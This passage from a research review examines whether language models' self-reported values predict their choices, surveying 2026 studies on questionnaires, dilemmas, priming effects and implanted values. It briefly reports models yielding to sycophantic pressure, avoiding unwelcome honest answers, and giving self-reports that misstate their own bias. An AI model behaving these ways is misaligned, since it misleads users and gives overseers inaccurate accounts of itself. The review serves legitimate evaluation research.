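where $b$ is the number of cases in which a model rejected the value both times and $m$ the number in which its two answers conflicted. The averages ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, and Shen and colleagues call the gaps alarming.

The F1 score leaves out every case in which a model endorsed the value in both its statement and its action, and models endorsed 70% to 80% of the values. The researchers acknowledge that random answers with that balance would score about 0.3. Statement and action matched in 81% to 86% of cases. They conflicted about equally often for GPT-4o mini (15.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (15.0%), but the two models' F1 scores were 0.56 and 0.41.

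People's choices don't always match their stated values either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people the Portrait Values Questionnaire, then everyday problems from Reddit, each with four possible actions written to express different values. Questionnaire answers correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A weak correlation is therefore not evidence that a model is hiding something or that its self-reports are unusually poor.

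Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried to match the measures of stated and revealed values more closely. They turned questionnaire items into statements about giving advice, then wrote scenarios in which a user needs that kind of advice. They compared stated and revealed values only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of human raters agreed on the best action. Without this limit, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side would look inconsistent for making a sensible exception when the other person is doing harm.

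All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The midpoint of the scale and a 50% rate aren't really comparable, because the rate depends on how attractive the scenario's writer made the impulsive option. The bigger problem with the self-reports is that they often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

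### How the form of the question changes the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison by Chiu and colleagues on 24 models, but also let the models answer that two values mattered equally or that it depended. When the researchers allowed these answers only in the direct questions about values, stated values matched choices in the dilemmas much more closely across the models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

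The likely reason is that models forced to choose had been ranking values they had no preference between. Between 48% and 100% of their answers to the direct questions were now neutral, and the researchers ranked the values using only the rest. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because some chose the neutral option nearly every time and left few other answers to base a ranking on. So the same model's gap between stated and revealed values can appear large, small or reversed, depending on which answers the researchers allow.

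Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. Many of the models, including all the Claude models, then agreed less with their own ranking. If the models had only failed to recall their stated values, the reminder should have increased agreement.

Stated and revealed values tend to agree more when the question and the behaviour concern the same narrow thing. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models to transfer money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error. They counted how often each model tried again, and separately asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how much it liked the idea of a donation to that recipient. Liking and persistence correlated at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

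Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this idea directly. The usual personality questionnaire covers the Big Five, which are broad traits such as agreeableness, and such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour even in people. The theory of planned behaviour instead asks about one behaviour in one setting, for instance whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks:

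- a card game that measures risk-taking;
- a test of sycophancy, in which others press for a particular answer;
- a test of honesty about their own confidence;
- a test of implicit bias, such as associating certain groups with certain words.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, about the same as in people. The best correlations for the Big Five on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. On the bias test, the specific questions had a correlation of −0.59, so the models reported a firmer intention to avoid bias under the settings where they were more biased. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, but a developer who took the answers at face value would wrongly conclude that a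 firmer intention meant less bias.

These correlations are within one model, across about 54 combinations of question version, system prompt, random seed and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). They show whether a model's statements and behaviour vary together, but not whether the questions could rank different models correctly, which is how Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues tested self-reports.

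### A common cause or the influence of an earlier answer

A model's answers about itself and its behaviour can correlate within one conversation for two reasons. Something lasting in the model may shape both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the earlier questions and answers, still in the model's context, may influence what it does next, which they call priming. Suppose a model rates itself as likely to resist group pressure and then does resist when several people insist on a wrong answer. It may have a lasting tendency to resist, or it may be continuing the text of a conversation that already describes it that way.

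Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations prevents a model's earlier answers from influencing its behaviour on the task, but leaves any common cause in place. The table shows the researchers' results from doing this, and the last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Report with behaviour, same conversation | Report with behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement with behaviour in the other |
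|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour was unrelated to their earlier behaviour, so the questions must have been steering it. Honesty kept most of its link, which points to a common cause. Across all the tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive link. The link for the largest Qwen model fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

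But a common cause need not be a value. The separate conversations still shared a system prompt and a temperature, and a prompt that makes a model more cautious could shift both its answers and its behaviour. The design does show that a same-conversation test can make a questionnaire look valid when it isn't. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) give a similar warning in *Alignment Revisited* and recommend starting afresh for every prompt, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

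Asking the models to play characters from 30 different descriptions made their self-reports more varied and more consistent between conversations, but none of the nine models that lacked a clear link between stated and revealed values acquired one.

### Choices that resemble tests

All of this assumes that the choices are a fair sample of behaviour. An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they usually aren't in tests of concern for animals. In one such test, a user asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. The question doesn't mention welfare, but a DeepSeek model's reasoning immediately identified it as an ethical choice. Most online text that mentions both options comes from animal advocates, so a model could reproduce their conclusion by completing a familiar pattern, even without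 detecting a test.

The essay recommends hiding the ethical question in realistic work and describes two attempts. In MANTA, a simulated user raises economic and cultural objections over several turns. In TAC, the model acts as a travel agent that searches for excursions and books one of three, one of which involves cruelty to animals. Models booked elephant trekking in TAC after condemning it in response to the simple question. The essay concludes that researchers should measure habits in particular contexts and stop assuming that models have general values.

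That conclusion goes further than the booking result supports. A model that books the trek may care little about elephants, put the customer's wishes first, or never have considered the elephants while comparing prices. A person who gives to animal charities can book the same trek by oversight. The essay's point about clues is stronger, but realism is hard to achieve. TAC replaced its handwritten search results with saved real ones, and at least one model noticed that these were out of date.

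Many so-called revealed measures are also hypothetical. Gu and colleagues compared answers to general questions with choices in specific scenarios, and the probability of choosing a principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, the general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. An accurate belief about people in general is consistent with any choice by Peter.

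Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a hypothetical dilemma can't reveal a model's preference because the choice has no consequences for the model. They had each of 20 models carry out whichever task it chose. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, a preference that a questionnaire might easily miss. Having to do the task is a consequence of a sort, although nobody knows whether a longer task is a burden to a model. The researchers didn't ask the models to state the same preferences, so the study can't show how large the gap between stated and revealed preferences would be when models have to carry out their choices.

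### Four readings of a gap

Suppose a model puts privacy near the bottom when asked and at the top when it chooses. There are at least four explanations.

One explanation is that the self-report is wrong. The model does favour privacy, but the text it produces about itself was learned separately. Contreras leans towards this view and suggests that training produces a coherent picture of a helpful assistant without tying that picture to the model's behaviour.

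**The choice task is unrepresentative.** The model may favour privacy only in the situations that the test includes. Huang and colleagues' results raise this suspicion, because their ten models chose almost identically (correlations of 0.99 or more) and the average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99. All ten models may have the same values, or the actions written for some values may have been better advice. In the second case, any sensible respondent would choose those actions, and the profile would mostly reflect how the options were written.

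**Measures of stated and revealed values concern different things.** A model might rank "privacy" low as an abstract principle and still protect patients' files. Chiu and colleagues found that privacy ranked about six places higher when a choice affected people than when it affected other AI systems, so the word covers at least two priorities. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their replies to concrete conflicts. Tradition and benevolence rose in relative importance in all ten, and conformity and power fell in nine. If each model were misdescribing itself in its own way, the changes should be more mixed. The shared direction suggests that the two tasks measure different things, though similar training could also have given all ten models the same inaccurate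 self-description.

**The model may have no stable value.** It may produce whatever ranking the wording suggests. Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower the models' expressed values as intended in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, by asking them to argue for one side. This shows that models follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of what they favour without any. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times with little randomness. On a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematics problems hardly varied. However, a model could be inconsistent about emojis and still have settled views on privacy. Contreras provides better evidence, having found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated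 orders (an average correlation of −0.07).

A correlation between two measures can't decide among these readings. Let $a$ be the correlation of the self-reports with the true value and $b$ that of the choices. If their errors are unrelated, then

$$r = a \times b.$$

The correlation of 0.09 that Contreras found could come from accurate behaviour ratings and nearly useless self-reports ($0.1 \times 0.9$), from the reverse ($0.9 \times 0.1$), or from two poor measures ($0.3 \times 0.3$). The self-reports and behaviour ratings could also be accurate measures of two different values that correlate at 0.09. If the models have no stable value, $a$ and $b$ don't refer to anything. Testing more models would make the estimate of $r$ more precise but wouldn't show which of these cases applies.

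### Why the more consistent measure may still be wrong

When stated and revealed values disagree, researchers often trust the measure that gives more consistent results. Chiu and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.762 for revealed rankings and 0.550 for stated ones in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.692 and 0.629 in GPT-4o. They conclude that choices are the more reliable guide. Huang and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores more than choices (9.3% versus 2.5%).

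The comparison by Chiu and colleagues isn't quite like for like, because they checked the stated rankings across five wordings but the revealed rankings across five kinds of setting, such as healthcare and education. Each stated ranking came from 240 questions. The five settings probably averaged more than 300 dilemmas each, and one dilemma can involve several values, so more of the noise would have cancelled out in the revealed rankings.

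Even a fair comparison wouldn't show whether a model's choices reveal its values, because choices can be as consistent as questionnaire answers for other reasons. If the cautious action usually protects privacy, privacy will rank near the top every time for a model that always picks the more cautious action, even though its choices reflect caution rather than concern for privacy.

Contreras reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of the self-reports, but reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62 for the human ratings of behaviour. Anyone who trusts the more consistent measure would therefore have to believe the self-reports in this study but the choices in the study by Chiu and colleagues.

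### What implanted values could separate

With an implanted value, researchers can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately if an independent check has shown that the implant worked. The table gives the result that would support each reading.

| Reading of the gap | Result with implanted values that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong self-report | The choices detect the value and the self-report misses it |
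| Unrepresentative choice task | The self-report detects the value and the choices miss it, although the model acts on it elsewhere |
| Different constructs | Each measure responds to a different implant |
| No stable value | Both measures detect the value and agree, but they still disagree on ordinary models |

The first two rows are the easiest to test. Plunkett and colleagues already separate them for preferences about flats and refrigerators by comparing targets, choices and reports. To test for different constructs, researchers could train one copy of a model to protect users' data in its work and another to rank privacy highly in abstract discussion. If the dilemmas detect only the first copy's training and the direct questions detect only the second's, the two instruments measure different values, and disagreement between them doesn't mean that either is faulty.

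The inference in the last row is weaker. Organisms have stable values because researchers trained them in, so they can't show that another model lacks one. If both measures work on organisms but disagree on an ordinary model, the model may have no settled priority, but it may instead have two different ones, or one too weak for either measure to detect. Implanting a value at several doses would help with the last possibility by showing how strong the value must be before the two measures begin to agree. Researchers could also build organisms that favour privacy in some settings but not others, and check whether the ordinary model's pattern of scores is closer to theirs than to that of organisms with one steady value.
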